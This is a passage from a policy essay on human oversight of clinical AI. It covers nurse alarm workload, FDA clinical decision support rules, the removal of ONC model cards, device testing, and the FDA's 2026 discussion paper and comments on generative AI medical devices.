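Even with a timely warning, the nurse may not know enough to act. Now that the device adjusts the drug, she checks the patient less often than when she did it herself and may lose track of the patient's condition, which the FDA calls loss of situational awareness. She may also be unsure which mode the device is in. If she stops the device without replacing the drug, she could make things worse. Her skills may also have faded, as some researchers suspect happened to the Polish endoscopists, and the cases she has to take over are likely to be the hardest ones.

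Finally, she may be busy elsewhere. If she supervises 12 devices overnight, and each needs her for 15 minutes once every 8 hours on average, she will spend an average of 22.5 minutes of every hour on takeovers. If the alarms come at random, more than a third will sound while she is dealing with another, and with 24 devices, three-quarters will. A network failure could set off all the alarms at once. Oskowitz hopes that AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients, but that works only if very few of those patients need a doctor at the same time.

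Prescription software raises a different timing problem, because doctors may discover its errors only after many patients have received the wrong drug. Suppose doctors check a random 10% of renewals after the AI issues them. On average, the first dangerous renewal they check will be the tenth dangerous one the AI has issued. If they notice only 60% of the dangerous renewals they check, the first one they catch will be, on average, about the seventeenth. The state can then halt the programme, but it also has to warn the patients who have already collected their drugs and find another way for everyone else to get refills. Shorter renewals would help, because a mistaken 30-day supply exposes the patient to a third as much of the drug as a 90-day supply.

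### Oversight where clinicians are scarce

All these controls depend on somebody being available to take over. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, argue that every autonomous diagnostic system should have a human override path, even in poorly funded health services. A patient or clinician could then ask for a health professional to review the result before anyone acts on it. Health services would check for an override path before buying a system and reject any system without one, however accurate.

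One of Brown and Yamoah's examples is software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays in Tanzania. Screening programmes can use it in remote places without internet access or a trained reader. They say patients are not told that software has read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a second opinion. If the software misses the disease, a patient may go home untreated and infect others.

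The objection is that these programmes use AI because they have no radiologist. If the law required a specialist to review each result, some programmes would have to close and others would build up long queues. Without unsupervised readings, many patients would get no reading at all. On this view, the state, rather than a clinician, should provide the oversight by testing and certifying the software before anyone uses it.

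This would move the burden to regulators, who may also be scarce. Brown and Yamoah cite a 2024 count in which seven African countries had drafted national AI strategies and none had put formal AI regulation into effect. Certification also gives a health worker no guidance on what to do about a patient whose result looks wrong.

How far the two positions conflict depends on what an override path requires. In a clinic that screens 200 people a day, mandatory review means 200 extra readings. If review happens only on request and 5% of patients ask for it, there are 10 extra readings, which a radiologist in another city might manage. Brown and Yamoah mostly describe review on request, although they also write that mandatory review should be required where it is missing. Review on request is much easier to defend where specialists are scarce.

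Review on request would still miss many of the worst errors because, as in other screening, patients whom the software wrongly clears have little reason to ask for it. It could help to give a laboratory test to anyone with a persistent cough, whatever the software reports. A nurse or community health worker could apply this rule without being able to read an X-ray.

Nobody has yet shown that such arrangements work. Brown and Yamoah call their principles hypotheses and want researchers to study whether override paths are feasible in clinics with few resources. The problem is harder with the symptom-checking chatbots they describe in Ghana, which people use on their phones with no health worker present. If a chatbot wrongly advises a user to stay at home, only that user can override the advice, unless the service also provides a way to reach a nurse.

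## US rules on reviewable advice and product documentation

US law sometimes exempts software from a regulator's review when it advises clinicians rather than patients and the clinicians can check its advice. A company that shows the basis of each recommendation may be able to sell its product without asking the FDA, but it may need the agency's permission if the product gives an unexplained score for the same patients. Separate rules, which the federal government is now withdrawing, required makers of electronic health records to tell users how developers had built and tested the predictive tools in those records.

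### Four conditions for exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, traces it to a section of that Act that took some software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The software has to meet four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and other law firms' summaries set out:

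1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
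4. It is meant to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

The first condition rules out the head-scan program, however well it explains its results. The third rules out advice to patients, which CITI Program, a training provider, describes as "generally device territory". Reviewability can therefore exempt only software that advises professionals using the medical record, though this category includes a great many risk scores and treatment suggestions.

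One hypothetical product, an antibiotic adviser, reads a patient's test results, allergies and kidney function from her record. It lists three suitable drugs, shows the guideline passage that supports each one and warns that her latest kidney result is eight months old. Another hypothetical product scores every patient leaving hospital from 0 to 100 for the risk of a blood clot in the lung. Its maker does not disclose the inputs or how the software combines them, so the doctor sees only a number, such as 78.

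| Condition | Antibiotic adviser | Clot score |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met: it uses results already in the record | Met, if it does the same |
| Medical information | Met | Probably met, though nobody outside the company can confirm the inputs |
| Recommendations to a professional | Met: it offers a list of options | Disputed: it gives a single figure for one disease |
| Basis open to independent review | Met: she can compare each drug with the guideline and the record | Not met |

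The doctor can examine the patient and form a second opinion about clots, but she still cannot tell whether the 78 came from a recent operation or from a diagnosis entered by mistake. The maker can apply for FDA authorisation or redesign the product so that she can tell.

### What the FDA asked for in 2022

The statute does not specify how much the professional must be able to see. In 2022 guidance, the FDA recommended that makers state the product's purpose, intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data its developers used and how it performed in clinical testing. For each patient, the software should flag any important information missing from the record. Under this reading, the clot score's maker could not meet the fourth condition just by adding a list of influential factors.

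The agency also read the third condition narrowly. A list of treatment options counted as a recommendation, but a single specific diagnosis or treatment, a risk score for a particular disease, and advice for urgent decisions did not. The FDA cited automation bias, expecting clinicians to defer more to a single answer than to a list, and more when they had little time to think.

Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added limits with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). They had a point about single recommendations, because if the guidelines support only one drug for a patient, the maker of the antibiotic adviser would have had to add worse options to the list or seek FDA review.

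It is also unclear whether lists make clinicians more careful, as the FDA assumes. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong first choice far more often when they saw a ranked list than when they saw one plain answer. This is only one experiment, but it suggests the opposite of what the FDA assumes. The FDA's assumption about urgency is easier to accept, since a doctor with 30 seconds can review very little.

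### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under this policy, known as enforcement discretion, the product may still legally be a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The agency could reverse the policy without an act of Congress.

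The antibiotic adviser can now show one drug when the guidelines support only one. The new policy does not exempt the clot score, because the score's basis is still hidden. Time-critical use can still bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight, as can reliance on unvalidated data, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*.

Lawyers disagree about how much the revision matters. Cooley calls the updates "incremental". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and say it is unusual that the FDA issued them without seeking public comment. They quote Commissioner Makary's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, and note that the guidance never specifically mentions AI. The change may well be small for most products, but for a company whose software gives one answer, it could determine whether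 the FDA reviews the product.

The concession is awkward because, in practice, the maker is the first to decide that only one option is appropriate, when it designs the software. Suppose the adviser overlooks a recent culture result showing that the patient's infection resists the usual drug, and presents that drug as the only choice. A list of options might at least have reminded the doctor that there were alternatives.

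### When clinicians could check but don't

The fourth condition is about what the maker intends to make possible. The maker does not have to show how often clinicians review the basis, or whether they find mistakes when they do.

Suppose the antibiotic adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, and 30 are wrong. A doctor who opens the guideline passage notices 70% of the errors, while one who doesn't notices 20%. In a clinic where doctors open the passage for 90% of recommendations, wrong or right, they notice 19 or 20 of the errors. In a busier clinic where they open it for 10%, they notice seven or eight and the other 22 or 23 reach patients, although the product has the same legal status in both clinics.

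Opening the source doesn't always help either. CORA, the dermatology assistant that Chanda and colleagues tested, showed its sources in much the way the exemption favours, yet physicians often abandoned a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. A language model can also write a recommendation first and then find a citation that fits, so the passage the doctor reviews may not be the basis for the advice.

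Makers also judge for themselves whether their software is exempt. They need not apply to the FDA, so the agency may learn of a product only after hospitals have started using it. If the software is not a device, the device rules do not require its maker to report injuries.

There is still a reasonable case for the exemption. Doctors have always used textbooks and dosing charts that no regulator has tested, and software that finds the right page may do much more good than harm. If every such tool needed FDA review, some small companies would give up, and clinicians would go back to searching by hand or not searching at all. The exemption also gives companies a commercial reason to show their sources. As a safeguard, Congress allowed the FDA to bring exempt software back under device law, after public comment, if it finds the software reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health.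 But without reports of injuries, the agency may struggle to collect the evidence for such a finding.

A modest test before release, which none of the four conditions requires, would address much of this problem. The maker could give a few dozen doctors a realistic number of cases to review in a realistic amount of time, plant errors in some of the recommendations, and publish how often the doctors caught the errors and how often they overrode correct recommendations. This would cost far less than a clinical trial and would show whether the product is reviewable in practice, which a lawyer cannot determine by reading the screen.

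### Model cards in health records

A clinician who can't check an individual score may still be able to judge the tool that produced it. She might learn from its documentation, for example, that its developers trained it on patients much younger than hers. Between 2023 and 2025, the federal government made such documentation a condition for certifying health record software.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs the certification programme. It is voluntary for software makers, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024) revised the certification criteria for "decision support interventions".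 The new duties were due to start on 1 January 2025, according to a timeline from ONC (2023).

The main duties applied to predictive tools, which HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines as technology based on models that "derive relationships from training or example data" and produce an output to support decisions. This included a sepsis score derived from past patients' data but not a fixed limit on a drug's dose. Unlike the FDA's exemption, the rule did not depend on whether the tool was a medical device.

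Users had to be able to see 31 facts, or "source attributes", about each predictive tool that came with the certified software. They fall into a few groups:

| What a user might want to know | Facts on the list |
|---|---|
| Who is behind the tool? | The developer and the source of funding |
| What is it for? | Its output, intended use, patients and users, and whether it should inform, augment or replace a clinician's decision |
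| Where might it fail? | Uses that the developer warns against, known risks and known limits |
| What did it learn from? | Which patients the training data included and left out, how representative they were, and whether inputs include facts such as race or age |
| How well does it work? | Validity and fairness on test data, who tested it outside the original setting, and any studies of its effect on outcomes |
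| Will it keep working? | How the developer monitors, updates and corrects it |

This document is usually called a model card. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label in a letter about the later proposal to abolish the requirement. The developer of the record software also had to manage the risks of its predictive tools and keep the cards and its risk practices up to date.

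A card could meet the legal standard and still omit what a buyer most needed to know. For some facts, including the results of outside testing, the software could indicate that no information was available. This concession was sensible, because a disclosure rule can't produce a study that nobody has done. A hospital thinking of buying a clot score also benefits from knowing that nobody has tested it outside its original hospital. But a certified product could still contain a predictive tool with no evidence that it worked beyond the hospital where it originated.

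### The decision to remove the duties

HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the proposed rule known as HTI-5, appeared on 29 December 2025, less than a year after the duties began. It would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, including the one that contained the model cards. The final rule removes only 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 intact, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. But ONC removed both the model cards and the duty to manage risk, as proposed.

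HHS published the final HTI-5 rule on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), Nonalgorithmic's commentary on the rule, reports that the model card and risk-management duties end on that date, which is just under two years after they began.

Nonalgorithmic summarises three of ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. At the proposal stage, ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Clinical utility had indeed not been demonstrated, but the requirement had been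 in force for less than a year, which left little time to demonstrate it.

HHS expects the rule to save $1.55 billion. Pennic reports that this figure represents $108.1 million a year in perpetuity, discounted at 7% (108.1 ÷ 0.07 is about 1,544). It covers the whole rule, so it does not show how much the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed several of ONC's adjustments but did not mention the cards.

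Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments on the cards opposed removing them. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) had warned in August that the change would weaken oversight. It described the cards as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

Many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of devices, so ONC's argument that safety belongs to the FDA is hard to accept in full. The FDA doesn't review the antibiotic adviser, for example, because a doctor can check its advice, and ONC will no longer require its developer to document the model behind it. The FDA's guidance on the fourth condition still gives the developer a reason to explain the tool's methods and testing, but the guidance is not binding and doesn't give hospitals a standard list for comparing products. Nonalgorithmic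 argues that the rule against discrimination is now the only federal minimum standard for such tools.

### Buyers and bedside readers

Nonalgorithmic accepts ONC's claim that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside, but doesn't say how few. The claim would be plausible even if the cards were excellent. Suppose a hospital's clot score produces 40,000 results a year and its card takes five minutes to read. Reading the card for every result would take more than 3,300 hours. If six members of a purchasing committee each spent two hours on the card, they would spend 12 hours in total, and their decision would affect all 40,000 results.

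The two groups also need different information. The committee may learn from the card that the developers trained the score on patients with an average age of 54, and ask for a local test before using it in a hospital where the average is 79. A doctor on a night shift needs to know whether her patient is unlike the training data or has a test result missing, and an average is little help with that. She could see this in a short warning beside the score, but she probably wouldn't find it in time in a 31-item document behind a link.

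Some of the people who commented on the proposal therefore argued that the cards' real readers were hospital governance, procurement and safety teams. If they were right, low use at the bedside was a reason to drop only the display for clinicians, and ONC could have kept the duty to give buyers the facts. But their argument would be stronger with figures on how often hospitals rejected a tool, or restricted its use, because of something on the card. Small hospitals may also lack a committee that could assess the cards critically.

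Hospitals can still ask for the same 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask again whenever the model changes. Under the certification rule, buyers did not have to negotiate for this information. A large hospital group can probably insist on it, but a rural clinic with one possible supplier may have to accept whatever that supplier provides. Products will also be harder to compare if every buyer asks for a different list.

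Even a complete model card would not show how people use the tool after they buy it. Nonalgorithmic describes WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. If the clinicians left the AI's approvals alone, they approved about 58% of the requests that it had not. This is not an error rate, because some of those requests may have been ones that the AI passed on to clinicians without deciding. But it shows that human review changed many outcomes, which is especially important because the vendors' pay depends partly on savings from denials. A buyer might have learned from a model card who funded the tool, but the public learned of the reversals only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

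## FDA authorisation: what is tested about the device and its user

The head-scan program falls outside the exemption for reviewable advice, so its maker needs the FDA's authorisation. DataGuidance describes three main routes. High-risk devices need premarket approval. A device of low or moderate risk with nothing comparable on the market can go through the De Novo process. In premarket notification, or 510(k), the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. More than 96% of AI devices take the 510(k) route, according to American Hospital Association figures quoted by 24x7.

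A 510(k) review compares a new device with an earlier one, called the predicate, so gaps in the evidence for the predicate can persist. If the predicate's maker never tested whether radiologists noticed the device's mistakes, the FDA has less reason to ask the next maker to do so.

### Intended use and risk analysis

The maker must first state the device's intended use, and head-scan software could have several. As a triage tool, it would move suspicious scans to the front of the queue, and a radiologist would still read every scan as usual. As a reading aid, it would mark possible bleeds while the radiologist reads. It could also clear some scans on its own.

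The intended use a maker chooses largely decides what it has to test. For triage tools, the FDA has generally accepted tests of the software alone, together with evidence that specialists hear about urgent cases sooner, because the radiologist is expected to read each scan as she would have done anyway. But stating in the intended use that she reads independently does not ensure that she does, since she can see which scans the software did not flag. In the study by Taib and colleagues, mammography readers missed more cancers when the software left them unmarked.

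The maker then carries out a risk analysis, which involves listing what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how serious each harm is, adding safeguards and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Clinician review is a tempting safeguard because it costs the maker nothing. Suppose the program misses 100 of every 1,000 bleeds. If the maker assumes that radiologists will find 95% of those, only five patients remain at risk. If radiologists find 40%, which is close to what the mammography readers managed with AI, 60 patients remain at risk. Either figure can look reasonable in a risk file, and only a test with radiologists would show which is right.

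The international standard for this analysis, ISO 14971, ranks a safer design above warnings to the user. A maker that followed the ranking strictly would try to reduce the 100 misses before relying on anyone to catch them.

### Three tests that answer different questions

Makers can test performance in three ways, which are easy to confuse because all of them produce figures for accuracy. In an invented example, radiologists read 100 scans with bleeding, and the program misses ten of the bleeds:

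| Test | What the testers compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | The program's answers with the true diagnoses | It finds 90 of 100 bleeds |
| Readers with and without it | The radiologists' average results in each condition | 80 found without it, 89 with it |
| Noticing its failures | The same readers on the ten bleeds it misses | Six found without it, three with it |

The first two results would support authorisation. Only the third shows that the radiologists' catch rate has halved.

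OsteoDetect, software that marks wrist fractures on X-rays, went through the first two kinds of test before the FDA authorised it in 2018. Its maker ran the algorithm on 1,000 X-rays, then had 24 clinicians read 200 cases with and without the software. With it, their sensitivity rose from about 75% to 80% and their specificity from about 89% to 91%. These results are good evidence of an average benefit, but they don't show how often the clinicians found a fracture that the software had missed.

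Makers who run a reader study already have most of the data for the third test and need only report the results separately for the product's correct and incorrect outputs. But an accurate product makes few errors, so an ordinary set of cases may contain too few to measure reliably how often readers catch them. The maker would then have to add cases on which it knows the product fails, as Taib and colleagues did. A company may hesitate to do this because the added cases make its product look worse than it is.

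### Usability testing and labelling

Usability testing checks whether people can operate the device safely. In its 2016 human factors guidance, the FDA asks makers to identify critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if the user gets them wrong. It also asks them to watch at least 15 people from each user group perform these tasks under realistic conditions.

Whether this helps control depends on the list of tasks. If the maker of the head-scan program lists opening the alert, finding the scan and reading the mark, all 15 radiologists will probably pass. If it adds "recognise that a mark is wrong", some will fail, and the maker will have to change the display or defend the result.

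Fifteen people are enough to find many faults in an interface. If a button confuses one user in ten, there is a 79% chance that it will confuse at least one of the 15. But 15 people are too few to estimate precisely how often users notice errors. If nine of them notice a planted error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 84% (95% confidence interval). Usability tests therefore complement reader studies but are too small to replace them.

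The last step is the label, which includes the instructions for use. For software that detects and diagnoses disease on scans, a federal regulation requires the label to describe situations in which the device may fail or perform below its usual level, such as with poor images or certain groups of patients. This partly meets the overseer's need to know where the system tends to go wrong. But, like a model card, the label goes to the hospital and may never reach the radiologist. Labels also commonly state that the device does not replace clinical judgment, which makes the radiologist's responsibility clear but does not help her find mistakes.

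The FDA's draft guidance on what to submit for AI-enabled devices, which Innolitics reproduces, is not binding either. A reviewer can still press a maker for missing evidence, but the maker can dispute the request.

### How much clinical evidence authorised devices have

Researchers who want to know what makers tested have to rely mostly on the FDA's short public summaries. For *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) read the summaries for 903 devices. They found a clinical performance study reported for 505 devices (56%) and an explicit statement that there had been none for 218 (24%). Only 41 devices had a study they could identify as prospective, meaning it followed patients forward from the start, and 12 had a randomised one.

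Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) reached a rather different count in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*. Of 521 authorisations, they found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%) and classed 148 as prospectively validated. The two teams covered different periods and probably defined prospective and retrospective validation differently, so the exact share is uncertain. Both found that many devices reached the market without a public clinical study. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has noted that many AI devices undergo mainly retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as clinical conditions change.

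Software that measures the volume of an organ may need only a comparison with careful manual measurements, so the lack of a study with clinicians is not always a failing. It is more serious when the device's safety depends on how a clinician responds, because tests on archived scans cannot measure that response.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues found that recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation. Of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024, 60 had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

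That pattern fits the idea that clinical testing would have exposed some faults before sale, but the study can't establish this. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be more widely used, and they may be better at finding and reporting faults, so the type of company could explain part of the pattern. Many of the devices were also new, and a device authorised a year earlier could only have had an early recall, which inflates the share of early recalls. A recall may also concern a scanner's hardware or ordinary software rather than the AI.

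Recalls are a poor measure of oversight because the company may never hear about a program's mistakes if radiologists correct them every day without reporting them, and it won't hear about mistakes that nobody notices.

### The 2026 discussion paper and its two axes

These methods suit software with a fixed kind of input and output. A system based on a language model can receive almost any question and may answer it differently on different days. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, although Innolitics counts UpDoc, the insulin app, as a first narrow case.

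On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance. It changes no policy, sets no expectations for what makers must submit, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes. Formal policy may be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington notes that the FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its key guidance only years later.

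The FDA proposes to rate each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, giving information that directs an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The second axis is how serious the harm could be if someone relied on a wrong output. The table below shows roughly where three of the FDA's examples fall, and its final column lists what a person could still do about a mistake.

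| Function | How independently it acts | Harm from a wrong output | Chance to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the risk of a future heart attack or stroke | Informs without directing | Usually slow to appear | A doctor can recalculate the risk before treating anyone |
| Advises someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department | Directs an action | Possibly fatal within hours | Only the patient can reject the advice |
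| Starts the orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke | Acts alone | Possibly fatal bleeding | Staff can cancel only until they give the drug |

Risk depends on more than how independently the software acts. Software that prescribed antibiotics by itself for a confirmed strep throat would act as independently as the stroke software, but the FDA would rate it as less risky because a mistake would usually do less harm.

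The FDA wants to judge an output by what it does, whatever its wording. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that advice can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the advice less directive. A conversation can also start with general information and end with an instruction, so the agency would examine the way realistic conversations develop.

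Several of the FDA's ideas concern whether the user can check the device's answer, which is an advance on asking only whether there is a human in the loop. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency may rate functions for patients as riskier because patients may not recognise a mistake. The FDA is considering the same for measurements and laboratory-style results, since even a professional often can't verify them.

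The supervised position on the first axis is less convincing. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the axes to likelihood and severity in ISO 14971, and reasons that harm becomes more likely as autonomy increases and oversight decreases. But supervision reduces harm only to the extent that supervisors catch errors. A maker could move its product from "acts alone" to "supervised" by adding an approve button, so the rating should improve only if the maker has tested how people use the button.

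### Ten things to benchmark

Before sale, the FDA would assess these devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, with an examination followed by supervised practice. The examination, called benchmarking, consists of large numbers of test cases with no real patients at stake. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which the maker would use those that fit the device:

| Element | What testers would look for |
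|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Escalating in time as a case worsens, without sending everyone to hospital |
| Staying within its role | Resisting manipulation and gradual drift, without refusing reasonable requests |
| Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | No false confidence where evidence is contested or out of date |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
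| Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions and no hasty diagnosis |
| Calculation | Correct doses and units, and suspicion of implausible values |
| Communication | Clear language, no pressure on the user and attention to automation bias |
| Reliability | Stable answers when the question is repeated or reworded |
| Subgroup performance | Results across demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
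| Conduct when acting | Safe plans, recognition of faulty tools and human checkpoints before irreversible steps |

Testers would examine the finished product, including its instructions and safeguards, because the model underneath may behave differently inside another product. They would set their methods and pass marks in advance. Any expert or language model judging the answers would have to be independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer. The FDA is also considering whether outside organisations could run some of the tests or look after the test data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Keeping test data private would make it less likely that models had seen the answers during training, a known weakness of public benchmarks.

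Clinical deferral and human checkpoints affect human control most directly, but a benchmark can test only the device's part in each. Suppose a device would get 100 of 1,000 test cases wrong. It defers 80 of those to a person, along with 90 that it would have got right. The benchmark should record both numbers, because if it counted only the deferred errors, a device that deferred every case would score perfectly. But it can't measure what the person does with the 170 deferred cases. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who received a deferral message left more patients without needed treatment than clinicians working without AI.

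Checkpoints have the same limit. Testers can confirm that the software waits for approval before it orders an irreversible treatment, and they can try to trick it into proceeding without it, but someone still has to read the request. Machine tests are even less suited to automation bias, which is a tendency of the user. A benchmark might penalise overconfident wording, but only an experiment with people can show whether better wording makes them more careful.

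### Five forms of clinical confirmation

After benchmarking, the maker would confirm the results under real or realistic conditions. The FDA lists five ways to do this, roughly in order of rigour, and would not require a prospective study for every device.

| Form | What happens | What it shows about the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes records of past patients | Nothing |
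| Shadow deployment | It runs on live cases, but nobody giving care sees the output | Nothing |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors consult it | Something, if a clinician reviews its work as part of the test |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its handling of real cases | Whether experts find errors when asked to look for them |
| Prospective study | Patients and clinicians use it, sometimes in a randomised trial | Her catch rate and wrong overrides, if the investigators record them |

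A maker could therefore complete the first two forms, which cost least, without showing any output to the person who is supposed to correct it. That would be reasonable for a device that acts alone, since no one oversees it at the moment of decision. If a device's rating depends on supervision, at least one test should include the supervisor.

The FDA comes close to this when it discusses what to compare a device with, such as the consensus of a panel of clinicians or a "median clinician in practice". Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that for some uses the agency would assess the clinician and device as a team. Team results are more informative than the device's own score, but because they are averages, they can still hide a low catch rate.

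Lenz identifies a gap at an earlier step. Makers are supposed to derive their pass marks from a specification of what the device must do, but the FDA does not explain how to write one for a system with such varied outputs. For oversight, a maker could write a fairly concrete specification, for example that doctors must reject at least 70% of dangerous recommendations and no more than 5% of sound ones.

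Many device makers will build on another company's model and may know little about its training or weaknesses. A further idea is for the model's developer to voluntarily send the FDA a confidential file on such things as known failures, results for subgroups and plans for updates. According to Hall Render, reviewers could use the file without the device maker seeing it, and the maker would remain responsible for the finished product. This could improve the review, but it is odd from the point of view of tracing, because the FDA could know of a weakness that neither the maker nor the clinician knows about, although both may have to answer for its effects.

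### The comments of October 2026

The comment period ended on 19 October. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Vaidya describes the provider groups' demand that developers take responsibility for these devices. The other main disputes were over the grid, the standard of comparison and how much evidence was needed before sale.

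The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but wants clear criteria and worked examples. Without them, two makers could rate similar products differently. The Chamber, a business federation, also fears that sharp steps in the requirements would encourage companies to design around a boundary instead of reducing risk. The approve button shows that this concern is fair. The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to general claims of "competency", a word that may suggest human-like ability.

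The Chamber also opposes treating a function as riskier merely because patients use it. It would consider how an output leads to action, including whether a person reviews the output first and how qualified that reviewer is. This is partly sensible, since a note for discussion at the next appointment is less dangerous than advice to change a dose tonight. But a reviewer's qualifications are weak evidence of what she will catch, as the experienced mammography readers showed.

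ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine, argues that the FDA should compare a device with the care patients would get without it. For many people in rural or poor areas, that is a wait of several months or no care at all, according to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026). Suppose a doctor would miss 5% of serious illnesses and a device misses 15%, but 40% of patients can't see a doctor in time. Without the device, 43% of serious illnesses go undetected (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 100%). If everyone uses the device instead of a doctor, the figure falls to 15%.

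It would fall further, to 9%, if only people without a doctor used the device. ATA Action's argument therefore supports authorising the device for them, but does not show that it is good enough for everyone else. The FDA could write that restriction into the intended use, but it would be hard to enforce for an app that anyone can download. A health system might also find the device cheaper than hiring a doctor, even though the lack of a doctor was the reason to authorise it.

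The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, urged the FDA to keep rigorous premarket review and strengthen surveillance after sale, Targeted News Service reported on 2 November. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, wants most of the effort to move to after sale.

Similar disagreements predated the paper. According to the FDA's summary of an advisory meeting in November 2024, one speaker, Steinbrook, argued that some generative devices should start in Class III, the highest-risk class, or face new and more rigorous routes to authorisation. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that, soon afterwards, the industry group AdvaMed said the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its routes for the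 new technology.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics argues that it should. A study before sale tests one version of the product on one group of patients, months before launch, and its cost can ruin a small company. Monitoring continues as the model and the patients change, and it can reveal failures that nobody predicted.

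A hypothetical device illustrates the possible downside of the exchange. It gives 50,000 recommendations a month, and 0.3% of them are dangerously wrong, although the FDA would have accepted only 0.1%. Users catch half of these errors. Independent clinicians also review a random sample of 500 recommendations each month and recognise 80% of the dangerous errors in it.

After six months, the reviewers have checked 3,000 recommendations and expect to have found about seven dangerous errors. At the acceptable rate, they would expect two or three. If finding six or more triggers an investigation, they have a 72% chance of detecting the problem by then, and about a 4% chance of a false alarm if the device is acceptable. Over the same six months, users have failed to catch about 450 dangerous recommendations.

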